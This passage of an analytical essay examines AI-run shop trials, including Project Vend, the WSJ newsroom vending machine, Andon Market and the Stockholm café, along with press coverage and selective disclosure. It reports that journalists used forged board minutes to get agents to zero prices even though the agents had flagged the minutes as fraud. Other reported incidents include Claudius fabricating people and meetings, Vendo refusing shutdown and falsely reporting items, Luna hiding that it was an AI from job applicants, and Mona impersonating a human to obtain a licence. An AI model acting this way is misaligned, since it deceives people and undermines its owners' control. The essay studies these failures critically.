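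That remark suggests measuring how many customers return. A shop could take everyone who first bought something in a given week and count how many bought again within the next month. The payment system can usually recognise a returning card, so nobody has to ask for a name. If nearly all the buyers are new each week, the shop depends on sightseers, even if total sales are steady, but if a fair share come back, it has regulars. The result would be most useful when compared with the same figure for an ordinary café nearby, because any café near a tourist route will have many customers who never return. A few people might also come back only to show the AI to a friend.

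The figures reported for the two shops don't separate new customers from returning ones, so this section has to rely on revenue, head counts and visitors' impressions instead.

Revenue at Andon Market appears to have fallen. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts it at about $20,000 for the first five months, an average of $4,000 a month or roughly $130 a day. In the spring, Luna had estimated $6,000 to $8,000 a month. If the first month brought in $6,000, the other four averaged $3,500, a drop of about 40%; if it brought in $8,000, they averaged $3,000, a drop of about 60%. Luna's estimate may have been too high, in which case sales fell less and were low from the start. Either way, sales did not grow, so growth can't explain why the shop's balance fell by only $40,000.

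Press coverage had given the shop a strong start. On its home page, Andon Market called itself San Francisco's first AI-owned boutique and linked to a front-page story in the New York Times. Even so, an early visitor saw few customers and two employees with little to do, and left with a free sticker, according to iter.ca's *I went to the AI-run store in SF*.

The SFGate reporter who found the shop empty in September visited on a sunny weekday afternoon, on a street that gets plenty of foot traffic. According to Slashdot's excerpts, the stock reminded the reporter of an art museum's gift shop for children, with neat piles of unrelated paperbacks and very few snacks. Felix, the clerk, was not allowed to sell the reporter a root beer, so the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name, Olipop, as "lollipop". When IEEE Spectrum spoke to Felix an hour into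 a shift, two people had come in. Both had taken free pins and stickers and bought nothing.

One quiet afternoon is weak evidence of how busy the shop was over a month. The early visitor also found the shop quiet, so an empty shop in September doesn't by itself show that business had fallen. The reporters were also customers drawn by the novelty. SFGate's root beer is part of Andon Market's revenue, but probably no one from SFGate would have gone there for a drink if a person had been managing the shop.

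Luna's prices may have driven away ordinary shoppers but bothered sightseers less. etailment found *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* on sale for $48, when its normal price was $25. An employee said that many of the goods came from Amazon, where shoppers could order them themselves. Someone who wants a souvenir from the AI's shop may accept the extra $23, but someone who just wants the book will not. The telephone at the counter may likewise appeal to first-time visitors but annoy regular customers.

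### Why trade at the café collapsed

The café's decline was steeper. It had 50 to 80 customers a day in the spring, but fewer than ten purchases on most days in November. A purchase can cover several people, but even at two people per purchase, the café had lost more than half of its customers. Tuutti reports that on many days Mona's model usage cost at least as much as the café took in.

Fading novelty would produce this pattern, but so would a shortage of food to sell. When Nextgov/FCW's columnist visited in June, most of the menu was unavailable and Mona had not ordered any cinnamon buns. In the same period, Mona asked the staff why a table had not bought cinnamon buns and whether anyone had tried to sell them any. After Mona stopped ordering fresh food in the summer, the only food left was a wrapped chocolate ball that keeps at room temperature, according to Kenh14. Rubel Ali, a barista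 who had worked there since April, described groups of office workers and families with children who asked for food at lunchtime and left, some saying they would never come back.

Those people came for lunch rather than the AI, but the café had no lunch to offer, so Mona was turning away customers who could have replaced the sightseers. Mona had cut pastry waste to zero but apparently did not count the sales it lost by having nothing to sell. If Ali's account is typical, Mona's purchasing explains the collapse better than public boredom with AI does. That explanation rests on one barista's recollection, though, and the model changed from Gemini to GPT-5.5 before the June visit, so it is hard to know which model was responsible.

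A cheap device that counts people at the door would distinguish the two explanations. Fewer people would walk in if the novelty had faded, whereas if the problem was the food, just as many would walk in but more would leave without buying anything. Both could have happened, and the early crowds may have hidden the problem with the food for a few weeks, because people who come to look at a screen will often settle for a coffee.

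The café's survival doesn't show that people want it. In June, the columnist read on the café's screen that Mona had 18,486 kronor left out of 300,000, and the balance fell by 715 kronor before lunch that day. A café with two baristas and fewer than ten sales a day could not have stayed open until November on what remained, so Andon Labs must have added money or paid some of the bills itself.

### How much a few persistent customers matter

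Defenders of the agents can fairly object that hardly anyone argues for hours over a bag of crisps. This objection is strong if each dishonest customer costs the shop a fixed amount. Suppose an ordinary sale earns $1 and a persistent haggler costs the shop $10 in goods. The shop breaks even if one customer in eleven is a haggler. It will lose money quickly in an office where half the customers are hagglers, but make $89 per hundred customers on a street where one in a hundred is.

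In the newsroom, by contrast, one successful attack was enough, because Long and Barry changed the prices for everyone, not only for themselves. The risk of this kind of damage depends on whether at least one capable attacker turns up. If one customer in a thousand is a capable attacker, the chance of meeting at least one among a thousand customers is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. The Stockholm café would have served a thousand people within three weeks of opening.

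Real fraudsters may be more persistent than pranksters, or than journalists, who stop when the story is finished. A thief who finds an argument that works can profit from it by using it every day, trying it at every shop that runs the same software or selling it to others. But the insiders had advantages that few thieves would have. They could write to the agent all day from their desks, they knew the names of colleagues to put on forged papers, and nobody was going to call the police. Anthropic's staff also knew a great deal about how language models fail.

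The public shops have not tested this. A visitor to Andon Market talks to Luna for a minute while paying, with a clerk a few steps away. The café's telephone did not work when the columnist tried it in June, and Kenh14 reports that in November it only repeated the opening hours. So the lack of reported coups in Stockholm or San Francisco is not evidence that Mona or Luna would resist one.

In Anthropic's office and in the newsroom, the agent that talked to customers could also change what they paid. Few large shops give a cashier that power, and an owner could withhold it from an agent by fixing the price list and sending every exception to a person. This would have stopped both newsroom giveaways but done nothing about the eggs, and it would have removed some of the autonomy that the trials set out to measure.

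## How news organisations took part in the trials they reported

Staff at the Wall Street Journal and Fortune were customers in two of the trials, and they tried to break the agents that their own publications then reported on. CBS's *60 Minutes* only visited a shop in Anthropic's office and relied largely on what the company told it.

### Staging and fabrication

Staging an event means arranging it so that it will make a story. There is no evidence in any of the three cases of fabrication, which means reporting something that did not happen. When engineers stage a crash test, the damage to the car is real. The test shows what hitting a wall does to the car, but not how often drivers hit walls.

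Joanna Stern, who wrote the Journal's story, is relaxed about having her work called a stunt. In Semafor's *Joanna Stern on how AI told her to quit* (2026), a podcast host praised her vending machine video as an example of her "stunt type of stuff" and asked what her new media company would make. "Still stunts," she replied. She had also spent 2025 writing a book about using AI in as many parts of her life as possible. A machine that sold crisps at a sensible mark-up for three weeks would have given her much less to write about. This is a reason to ask which parts of the newsroom trial the journalists arranged, though not to doubt that the reported events happened.

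### The Wall Street Journal: host, customer and author

According to The Wall Street Journal, Anthropic proposed the newsroom trial in mid-November 2025, when it asked whether the staff would like to be the first outsiders to try a newer version of its shopkeeper. Other people outside Anthropic already had such machines. Andon Labs had installed seven by August, all at AI companies or firms close to the industry.

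Stern told her readers most of what they needed to know about the arrangement. She reported that the invitation came from Anthropic, that its red team had designed the experiment as a stress test, and that Andon Labs had set everything up. She also said that her colleagues were the customers and that she stocked the machine herself.

Stern wrote that the first version of Claudius needed her approval for its purchases. It bought the PlayStation 5, the live fish and the wine, the story's most famous detail, during this first phase, so if the newspaper followed its own procedure, Stern approved all three. An owner who wanted to make money would have refused. The purchases show what the agent was willing to buy after customers had tried to persuade it, but not that it could have got the money from someone who wasn't reporting on it.

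The reprint in To Vima omits the list of Claudius's duties, where Stern mentions approving the purchases, so its readers learn only that she loaded the shelves.

The newspaper could check a lot for itself. Its staff saw deliveries arrive and prices change on the touch screen, and they had their own messages with Claudius. Stern could also read a private chat between Claudius and Seymour Cash. But she had to trust Anthropic about how the model differed from the one it sells and how much worse earlier models would have done.

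Stern also reported a suggestion from Anthropic and Andon Labs that Claudius may have unravelled because its context window, the agent's working memory, filled up. Andon Labs' research gives this explanation little support. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) recorded when each of nine models filled its memory in a simulated business and when it stopped selling. The correlation between the two times was only 0.167, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full. A long history may still have contributed to the newsroom collapse, because the simulation had no journalists arguing with the agent, and agents with larger memories did worse in a separate experiment. Stern attributed the explanation to the companies but did not mention this evidence against it.

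### Fortune: a test before its own conference

Fortune had more roles than the Journal. Its staff tested the agent Vendo, its conference hosted the agent's maker as a speaker, and its business editor reported what he said there. The session's moderator, Kristin Stoller, was the magazine's editorial director and a co-chair of the conference. Fortune writes in its description of the session video, *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona*, that it "decided to get in on the experiment".

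The summit was invitation-only and cost $1,995 to attend. Fortune's event page lists Cognizant, BCG and Thomson Reuters as sponsors, but not Andon Labs or Anthropic, so there is no sign that either paid for the session. Fortune still had a reason to want the session to be entertaining, because it was selling places.

Lichtenberg disclosed that Fortune's staff had done the testing and that the interview took place at the magazine's summit. In a note at the end, Fortune said that its journalists had used generative AI as a research tool and that an editor had verified the information.

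Fortune's staff could see how Vendo handled their requests, but they had to rely on Lukas Petersson's account of events elsewhere. He told the summit that the Stockholm café had passed an inspection by Sweden's labour protection authorities, and the article cites no other source for this.

The article also repeats some of Andon Labs' framing as its own. Lichtenberg writes that the idea behind the machine in Anthropic's office was to let an agent run a business with "no human input", but Anthropic had reported six months earlier that the agents still needed a lot of human support. The session description wrongly describes Andon Labs' technology as "powered by Claude" in everything from restaurants to radio stations, although the Stockholm café had opened with Google's Gemini in charge.

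### 60 Minutes: a visit to Anthropic's office

The *60 Minutes* interview aired on 16 November 2025, according to *Anthropic CEO warns rising AI autonomy poses critical risks* (Çelebi, 2025). Correspondent Anderson Cooper interviewed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Logan Graham of the Frontier Red Team. CBS staged less than the other two outlets did. Cooper stood by the machine while Graham explained how it worked, and CBS does not report that Cooper ordered anything or tried to trick the agent.

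Everyone CBS News quotes about the shop in its web story works for Anthropic. Cooper could see the machine and read the messages Graham chose to show him. In one, an employee complained of paying $15 for 120 grams of Swedish Fish, a kind of sweet. Cooper had to rely on Graham for the size of the losses, described only as "quite a bit of money", and for an account of how one of Graham's team tricked Claudius out of $200 by inventing an earlier promise of a discount.

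CBS made it clear that Anthropic was describing its own experiment. In the main report, *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei also responded to the criticism that Anthropic's approach to safety is "safety theater", saying that some of the company's claims can be verified now, while others depend on the future.

The web story presents Seymour Cash as the solution to the scams. A month later, Anthropic disclosed that Seymour Cash had approved most requests for leniency and might even have been a hindrance. An outsider could have discovered this only from the shop's records, not by looking at its fridge.

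### How much the newsroom shop lost

The Wall Street Journal reported Claudius's loss as "hundreds of dollars" in the headline and in the caption to Stern's nine-minute video, *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine*, but as more than $1,000 in the text of the article.

The two figures probably describe different moments. The larger one refers to the end of the first version's time in charge, and the next sentence mentions that the newspaper returned the PlayStation. A new PlayStation 5 cost about $500 to $750 in the United States at the time, depending on the model. A full refund would have reduced a loss of just over $1,000 to about $250 to $500, which fits the headline.

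The first reading of "in the red" is more likely. If the phrase meant that the balance had fallen more than $1,000 below zero, the total loss would have been over $2,000, because Claudius started with $1,000. Returning one console would not have reduced that loss to hundreds. The second version later sold some goods and gave others away, and the newspaper published no closing balance. "Hundreds of dollars" is therefore the best figure available for the whole trial, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

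Most retellings kept the larger figure and left out the refund. Ben's Bites' *In an experiment, Claude ran a vending machine in the WSJ newsroom* linked to the article with a headline that put the loss at "$1,000+". The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish* reported losses above $1,000 "within three weeks". Slashdot's *Anthropic's AI Lost Hundreds of Dollars Running a Vending Machine* (2025) used the smaller sum in its headline but wrote that the business "ended" more than $1,000 in the red. WBUR's *Letting an AI bot run a vending machine* (2025) introduced an interview with Stern on Christmas Day by warning listeners that they could lose "a whole lot of money".

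Slashdot's summary also combined the two versions. It mentioned the $80 limit on purchases and then the PlayStation, and a reader objected that the figures were inconsistent. The limit applied to the second version, whereas the first had bought the console with human approval.

The most consequential error is in Wilkins's *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*, which would lead readers to blame Anthropic's best model for a purchase made by one it had already replaced. The article calls the agent the "latest version" of Claude, and the caption calls it Anthropic's "most advanced AI model". But the agent that bought the PlayStation ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic had published security tests of that model's successors, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, by July. The second version ran on the much newer Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic released the stronger Opus 4.5 on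 24 November, while the trial was still going on.

Wilkins also wrote that the disaster forced the team to end the trial after three weeks. The Journal reported that Andon Labs "pulled the plug" but gave no reason. The word "bankrupt" comes from a mock résumé at the top of Stern's article, not from any financial accounts.

A database entry can distort the story in a different way. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* lists the newspaper and Andon Labs as the parties harmed, though both had agreed to a test meant to find failures. An automatic classifier has labelled the cause "unintentional". A researcher who counted such entries to measure how often AI agents harm businesses would be treating failures in a planned test as harm from normal use.

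### The email to the FBI

The best-known story from the *60 Minutes* coverage came from a simulation run before the office shop opened. Graham told Cooper that Claudius, after ten days without sales, had closed its business, noticed that it was still paying a $2 fee and drafted an email to the FBI's cybercrime division. CBS stated that this was a simulation and that its emails were never sent, but it told the story in the middle of an article about the office machine and used the same name for both agents.

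The quoted messages match those in the Vending-Bench paper of February 2025, where the agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Backlund and Petersson ran that model five times, and this was the shortest run, at about 18 simulated days. It went wrong in steps:

1. The agent believed that its orders had arrived before they had, so it could not stock the machine.
2. It wrongly assumed that ten days without sales meant that the business had failed. The real rule was ten consecutive days of being unable to pay the fee.
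3. It announced that the business was closed, which did not stop the $2 daily charge.
4. It treated the charge as theft and reported it to the FBI. By its own later count, the thieves had taken $24, or twelve days' fees.

The simulation then sent the agent an automatic reminder to continue its mission, as it did whenever the model stopped using its tools. The agent refused. CBS attributed the reminder to "administrators", which makes it sound as if the agent was defying orders from people.

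The same model started each of its five runs with $500 and finished with an average net worth of $2,217.93. The one person who tried the task, for five hours, finished with $844.05. The email is therefore good evidence that the model could fail badly after misreading a delivery date, but a poor guide to its average performance.

Later accounts departed further from the original. BGR's *An AI Chatbot Tried To Contact The FBI* set the episode in Anthropic's office and added a reason why the email did not go out. Museum of Failure's *Anthropic Project Vend* called it the "final straw" for the office shop and placed it after the agent's claim to be wearing a blue blazer. That order is impossible because Andon Labs published the email before the shop opened.

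| Account | Where the episode happened | Who told the agent to continue | What became of the email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backlund and Petersson | A simulation | An automatic reminder | The agent used a simulated business's email tool |
| CBS News | A simulation before the office shop | "Administrators" | Never sent |
| Çelebi | A "10-day simulation" | "Administrators" | The agent "contacted the FBI", according to the summary under the headline |
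| BGR | Anthropic's office shop | The team overseeing Claudius | The developers, who monitor outgoing messages, did not let it through |
| Museum of Failure | Anthropic's office shop, during a slow week | Not mentioned | Drafted |

The setting matters because an agent's emails waste police time only if they reach the real police. BGR also says the office shop had a safeguard that neither CBS nor the paper describes. A reader might conclude that Anthropic had tested its monitoring of the agent's messages in the real shop and found that it worked.

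### What reporters gained by taking part

Reporters who help to create an event can't report on it as bystanders, but taking part gave the Journal evidence that CBS did not have. The best example is the private chat between the agents. When Katherine Long presented her forged board minutes, Claudius told Seymour Cash that they appeared to be fabricated and called them a fraud attempt. Seymour Cash demanded that one of four named people confirm the meeting, and told Claudius to accept no orders until a board member had verified them, but the two agents then talked it over and gave in.

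The agents recognised the forgery and obeyed it anyway, so teaching them to spot fake documents would not have been enough. They also needed a limit they could not override, such as a fixed price list. An article that reported only the outcome would have led readers to think the agents just needed to get better at detecting forgeries.

This finding largely disappeared as the story spread. The Decoder wrote that both agents accepted the document "without question", and Slashdot wrote that they accepted it as legitimate. To Vima's reprint introduces the conversation between the agents but omits the messages. Even Stern's original article doesn't quote the messages in which Seymour Cash reversed its position. It describes them only as a "tailspin", so readers can't tell which argument worked.

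Holding the trial in a newsroom also gave it some independence, because Anthropic did not control the building, the customers or the article. Stern was free to criticise the result, and she called it a complete disaster. Andon Labs still set up the software and switched the agent off at the end.

A sceptic could argue that the result embarrassed Anthropic less than it seemed to, because a red team wants its system to fail. The statistics blog FlowingData assumed that the company knew what would happen. This is plausible for the first version, because Anthropic had already seen many of the same problems in its own office. It is less plausible for the second version, because its collapse showed the limits of an improvement that the company was about to announce.

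The Journal could have kept these advantages while staging less of what it reported. Someone with no part in the story could have approved the purchases, with instructions to refuse anything a shop owner would. The newspaper could also have published the complete chat and a closing balance, which would have shown how much the shop lost and why Seymour Cash changed its mind.

### Telling evidence from colour

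One way to tell evidence from colour is to replace a detail with a duller one and see whether the finding changes. If Claudius had ordered a pot plant instead of a live fish, the Journal's story would have been less funny but would have shown the same thing about the agent's purchasing, so the fish is colour. The zero prices are evidence because they appeared on a screen in front of the staff, under two different versions of the agent, and ended the shop's income each time.

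The quoted exchange about the forged minutes is even stronger evidence, because it records what the agents had worked out before they gave in. Vendo's false notes that it had obtained certain items are also strong evidence. Fortune's staff could compare the notes with what had arrived, and Andon Labs had no reason to invent an error that makes its product look worse. The same is true of Claudius's claim to one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash beside the machine, which Stern saw her look for.

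Remarks about what the agents felt or wanted are much weaker evidence. Graham told Cooper that the agent in the FBI episode had a "sense of moral responsibility", but the paper traces its behaviour to a mistake about a delivery. Petersson wondered whether Vendo's refusal to shut down might reflect an instinct for self-preservation, but Fortune reported no test of that idea. When the newsroom trial ended, Claudius said its biggest dream was to show that a digital agent could build something meaningful with humans, but a language model can produce such a farewell regardless of how its shop performed.

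The complaint about the Swedish Fish is a small piece of evidence that Claudius did not sell everything too cheaply, since somebody paid the equivalent of $125 a kilo for the sweets. However, Graham chose the message, and CBS gives no date for it.

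## What the developers gain from publicity and what they leave unpublished

Most of what outsiders know about the shops comes from messages and figures that Anthropic and Andon Labs chose to release, just as Graham chose which complaint about sweets to show CBS. Both companies benefit from the attention. Their reports can still be true, but readers need some idea of what the companies left out before treating a few good stories as a fair sample.

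### What Anthropic and Andon Labs sell

Anthropic sells access to Claude and is known for its safety research. A shop that does well suggests to businesses that Claude can do useful work, while one that does badly supports the company's argument that AI needs careful testing. Anthropic's phase-two report expresses both interests when it calls for safeguards general enough to catch strange behaviour, but not so restrictive that they "hold back the model's economic potential".

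Andon Labs sells tests, and according to AI Engineer its main customers are AI developers who want to know how well their models work unaided. It therefore earns much of its income from companies whose models it judges. Its other benchmarks have models direct household delivery robots and draw floor plans from photographs of flats. In *AI Safety as a YC Startup*, Petersson wrote that AI safety is a problem and that people pay to have problems solved. He wrote that the company sold mainly to researchers, and that such firms often have few potential customers and should charge more.

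Public fame probably does little to help Andon Labs sell tests to a few AI developers, but it may help with hiring. Y Combinator's recruitment page, *Jobs at Andon Labs*, describes the vending machine at Anthropic's office as "a huge hit".

Publicity could also bring Andon Labs customers, because since September 2026 it has been offering other people Pion, the software behind its shops. In the announcement, which Slashdot quotes, Andon Labs says that Pion lets people hand a business over to agents with access to email, a telephone, banking and a web browser. Andon Labs calls Pion a research preview and says it wants to make possible far more real-world experiments, in more fields, than it could run itself.

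In the spring the company had said Andon Market was "not for economic opportunity", according to Blooloop. It was talking about the shop and the idea of a chain of such shops, so Pion doesn't contradict the statement. But the shop now also demonstrates the software, and months of press coverage have introduced Pion to potential users.

Andon Labs has also warned about what such software might do. In August, Petersson told Inc. that developers were training models to be more ruthless in pursuing goals. In remarks that Barmann quotes, he said that if people let such models fire workers, "maybe this is a future humans don't want to live in". A month later the company opened the waiting list for Pion. A firm can sincerely fear a technology and still sell it, especially if it believes others will sell a worse version, but its warnings also draw attention to its product.

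### 18 December 2025 and the shop's website

Anthropic dated its phase-two report 18 December 2025. The Wall Street Journal published Joanna Stern's article about the newsroom shop the same day, according to a blog's copy, *The Wall Street Journal Let AI Run An Office Vending Machine* (2025). Boing Boing also covered the story that day, in Toohey's *AI vending machine lost $1,000 to social engineering* (2025).

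The shared date was probably planned, because Anthropic's report refers readers to the newspaper's website for details of how journalists got free goods. No published document shows who chose the date. Companies and newspapers often agree on a publication date, and such an agreement would not have given Anthropic control over what Stern wrote. Because of the shared date, anyone who looked up the newsroom shop's failure could find Anthropic's account of an improving shop the same day.

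Andon Labs used press coverage more directly. Andon Market's website listed the shop's appearances in the New York Times, USA Today, NBC News and KRON4 near the top of the page, above any description of the goods. The page was written as if by Luna, who took credit for every product, hire and decision about how the shop looked. It didn't mention the founders, who signed the lease and dealt with the permits.

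The press release for the opening told local media that an AI ran the shop, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. Luna had been less open with job applicants. Observer reports that it didn't always tell them in phone interviews that it was an AI, because it thought this "would confuse candidates and likely deter good applicants".

### Are the shops advertising?

Barmann complained that Andon Market has no clear purpose beyond marketing, but conceded that the stunt might also show how ordinary businesses will soon operate. Neatorama's *Can AI Run a Business?* (2025) criticized the newsroom trial, asserting without evidence that the machine went to the Wall Street Journal because it would bring publicity "if nothing else". Anthropic says its staff had lost interest in attacking Claudius and it wanted new testers. Both explanations could be true, since reporters could attack Claudius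 and also write about it.

Feedbagel's *How a WSJ Story About an AI Vending Machine Functions as Advertising* summarises a blog post that goes further, calling Stern's story "pure advertising" for both the newspaper and Anthropic. The evidence is flattery of Stern's colleagues, whom she describes as "world-class journalists" and Graham calls the most eloquent red-teamers he has ever seen. Both remarks are in the Wall Street Journal article, but the article also includes Stern's verdict that the trial was a complete disaster. Few advertisers would want that published, unless failure can also attract customers.

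A shop's failure can evidently attract an audience. Fortune used one to promote Petersson's session at a summit for chief operating officers, telling viewers of the conference video that Andon Labs had "gained notoriety" because the machine in Anthropic's office went "hilariously off the rails".

Readers can laugh at these failures because the losses were small and nobody was hurt. People who read that an AI runs a shop badly also learn that an AI can run a shop at all, which many would not have known. Admitting mistakes makes a company look honest, so readers may be more willing to believe it when it reports progress. A bad first attempt also makes the next one look better. Graham presented the newsroom's losses as progress when he told Stern that earlier models would have done far worse. Andon Labs has another reason to publish failures, because it sells the service of finding them.

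Publicity about an AI agent's failures helps its developer only when the failures are harmless. In April, SFist ran a story headlined "AI Store Manager Paying Female Employees Less, Can't Stop Ordering Candles". The candle orders are funny, but a company that hopes to sell management software has little to gain from an allegation of unequal pay.

In the companies' defence, both have published results that would make poor sales material. Anthropic reported its shop's losses and admitted that its AI chief executive may have been a hindrance. Andon Labs' August post on the dismissal showed that Luna struggled to control the employee as well as to track lateness. According to Barmann's summary, Luna approved a trip to buy snacks on the company card and then withdrew its approval, but the employee bought them anyway. When the employee announced another trip, Luna wrote "STOP", because nobody else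 was there to watch the shop. Observer reported an incident at the Stockholm café that was more serious than a bad egg order. Mona impersonated an Andon Labs employee when applying for an alcohol licence, because it expected officials to prioritise a human.

Andon Labs' broader defence of the shops is that it would rather run the first AI businesses itself and monitor every interaction. That is a reasonable argument, but it would be stronger if the company published more of what it found through this monitoring.

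A commercial motive does not make a finding false, but it is a reason to check the evidence. Claudius sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, whatever Anthropic gained by telling the story, and the Journal's staff saw the zero prices themselves. The companies' interests matter most where outsiders have to take their word for something, especially in the choice of what to publish, because true reports can mislead when others are left out.

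### Two examples of selective disclosure

Selective disclosure means publishing some results and withholding others in a way that can mislead people about the overall results. It can happen even when every published statement is true, as two examples with invented numbers show.

Example 1 is about rare events. Suppose an agent does something bizarre once in every 10,000 messages. Over 50,000 messages, it will do so about five times, and the chance of at least one such episode is more than 99%. If the developer publishes all five, readers will have five true stories. But five episodes in 500 messages could produce the same stories, and that agent would be misbehaving a hundred times as often. Readers can't tell from the stories how rare the behavior is unless the developer also publishes the total number of messages.

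Anthropic has not published a message total for Claudius, but it must be much higher than 900. Seymour Cash alone ruled on more than 900 requests for leniency, each of which took at least one message, and the agents also wrote to customers and sometimes to each other all night. The phase-two report describes about half a dozen mishaps and mentions that "many other such stories arose". The mishaps it describes could be the worst moments in many thousands of messages or typical of an ordinary week.

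Incident databases can't supply the missing total. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the newsroom's losses, but nobody reports routine sales in which an agent charges the right price.

Selective publication can distort the success rate that readers see. Suppose developers run 100 trials, of which 30 succeed, and publish 90% of the successes but only 30% of the failures. Readers will see 27 successes and 21 failures, so 56% of the published trials are successes, nearly twice the true rate. If failures make better stories and the two percentages are swapped, readers will see 9 successes and 63 failures, a success rate of 12.5%.

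| | All trials | Published when developers favour successes | Published when developers favour failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 30 | 27 | 9 |
| Failures | 70 | 21 | 63 |
| Share that are successes | 30% | 56% | 12.5% |

The agents are equally good in every column. A reader who suspects selective disclosure therefore can't assume that the truth is worse than the published record. Whether it is worse depends on which results the developer prefers to publish.

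### The blue blazer

The best-known episode from phase one suggests that amusing stories were more likely to be published than successful ones. On the afternoon of 31 March 2025, Claudius mentioned a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs, but nobody of that name worked there. When a real employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to look for another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*.

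The next morning Claudius told customers that it would deliver their orders itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it tried to send several emails to Anthropic's security staff. It then noticed that it was April Fool's Day, and its notes recorded a meeting that never took place, in which security staff said someone had altered it to believe it was human as a joke. It gave this explanation to its puzzled customers and went back to running the shop.

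Anthropic didn't publish only its successes, since it gave this episode its own section in the phase-one report and mentioned it again in the first paragraph of the phase-two report. The episode lasted about a day in a trial of about a month, and Anthropic doesn't mention any financial loss from it. The phase-one report doesn't include a count of the ordinary sales that Claudius completed during that month.

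Anthropic wrote that it would not claim from "this one example" that the economy would fill up with agents having identity crises. It said it did not know what had set the episode off, but noted that parts of the set-up were somewhat deceptive, such as presenting Slack to Claudius as email.

Anthropic may have included the episode because it was informative. A red team looks for unexpected behaviour, and Anthropic worried that such behaviour could distress customers and that many agents built on similar models might go wrong in the same way at once. Its reports don't show whether it chose the story for this reason or because it was funny. Either way, the episode was selected, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents behave like this.

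Newspapers then select again from what the companies publish. Suppose Anthropic is ten times as likely to describe a strange day as a dull one, and reporters are ten times as likely to repeat an account of a strange day as one of a dull day. A strange day is then a hundred times as likely as a dull one to reach newspaper readers. This double selection helps explain why many people know about the blazer but few know that Claudius was good at finding suppliers.

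Pion could reverse the selection, so that Andon Labs publicizes successes more than failures. The company can joke about the eggs and candles at its own shop, but a customer whose business fails because of the software won't find the failure funny, and software companies usually advertise the customers who did well. Counts of how many businesses start on Pion and how many of them close would be much better evidence than a handful of shops can provide. If Andon Labs publishes only case studies of satisfied customers, the 56% in Example 2 will be the more relevant figure.

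### What the Project Vend reports leave out

The table lists what an outsider would need in order to check Anthropic's conclusions about the office shop, and what its two reports contain.

| Item | Phase one | Phase two |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Short quotations, and part of the agent's instructions with the sums of money blank | Several messages quoted at length, but no complete conversation |
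| Number of interactions | No figure | No figure, though the leniency requests imply a minimum |
| Itemised costs | None; one chart of the shop's net value | None; charts of overall profit and of the margins on 15 products |
| Human interventions | A few examples | A few examples, and a statement that the agents needed "a great deal of human support" |
| Abandoned set-ups | None | Frank doubts about Seymour Cash, but no list of what the engineers tried and dropped |
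| Error rates | None | Relative changes, such as 80% fewer discounts, without the numbers behind them |

Anthropic hasn't published a list of the set-ups it abandoned, so readers don't know how many it tried and can't judge how much luck contributed to its profits. It says it experimented with various strategies, "some big and some small", and kept changing the system throughout phase two. If engineers try ten set-ups, none of them any good, and each has a 10% chance of a profitable month through luck alone, the chance that at least one looks like a success is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. Anthropic's profits lasted longer than a month, so luck is unlikely to explain all of them.

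The chart of product margins has a different gap, because it covers only the 15 best-selling products. A shopkeeper's worst stock choices are often goods that nobody buys, which can't appear in a list of best-sellers. The chart does include hats with the shop's own name on them, which Clothius sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic couldn't explain, so it doesn't show only successes.

Anthropic has good reasons not to publish everything. Its employees wrote to Claudius on the company's internal chat, and the report withholds the names of suppliers and the person who wanted the onions. The report also calls the project a "free-form experiment", so Anthropic may never have kept a tidy record of errors. But monthly totals of messages, sales, refunds and human interventions would not identify anybody, and software could count most of them.

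### Project Deal's appendix and Andon Market's screens

Anthropic published much more about Project Deal, its market for employees' belongings. The report gives the number of participants, the number of completed transactions in all four markets (782) and the p-values for the main comparisons. It also says that 61 of the 69 participants started the survey and 52 finished it, so readers can see how many opinions are missing. Anthropic included several results that showed no clear effect, and acknowledged in a footnote that one finding is in some tension with another group's research.

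According to the report, a linked appendix has "the data, estimation approach, and full regression results", but the blogger dgallitelli complained that Anthropic had not released the data. The appendix may describe the data without including the individual records that an outsider would need to repeat the analysis.

Project Deal also produced funny stories. One agent bought 19 ping-pong balls as a present for itself, and another bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. But Anthropic also reported that agents made 186 deals in the real market, so readers know the snowboard was one purchase among many. Anthropic could have published a similar total to put the stories about Claudius in context. The two projects shared a contributor, Keir Bradwell, whom Anthropic thanked for stocking one of the office shops and who co-wrote the Project Deal report.

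Andon Market publishes its sales as they happen. The SFGate reporter who visited in September saw a row of monitors showing every sale to the dollar. The shop was losing money, and the company could have hidden this by switching off the screens. The reporter also wrote that revenue lagged far behind what the shop spends on running its AI model. With revenue averaging about $4,000 a month, that would make the model one of the shop's larger expenses.

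Only people in the shop can see the screens. Readers elsewhere depend on visitors to write the numbers down, which is partly why the published figures are so patchy. The figures would be far more useful if Andon Labs posted them online each day and added the costs. Sales figures also can't show which decisions people prompted, or what Luna tried to do before somebody stopped it.

### The AI Village's merchandise shops

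The publisher AI Digest keeps a much fuller record of its AI Village, in which agents from several developers work towards a goal while the public watches. In summer 2025, AI Digest told four agents to open online merchandise shops and compete for the highest profit. *Create your own merch store* recounts the competition and gives the day and time of the main events.

The record includes help and sabotage from viewers, who could write to the agents. Some viewers solved the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. After Claude Opus 4 had spent more than 75 minutes trying to create its shop, a viewer worked out that the name was too long. Others invented market news, such as a claim that squirrel merchandise stocks were up 225%, and the agents redesigned their products to match. Readers can therefore see the part viewers played in these events. Anthropic's reports allow this only for the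 episodes the company chose to describe.

The same page also shows why a record needs checking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its summary, and AI Digest warns that it might contain inaccuracies. When the contest ended, an organiser named Adam checked the agents' accounts with Printful, a service that prints and posts goods to order, and announced the real results, which are in AI Digest's *Holiday* (2025).

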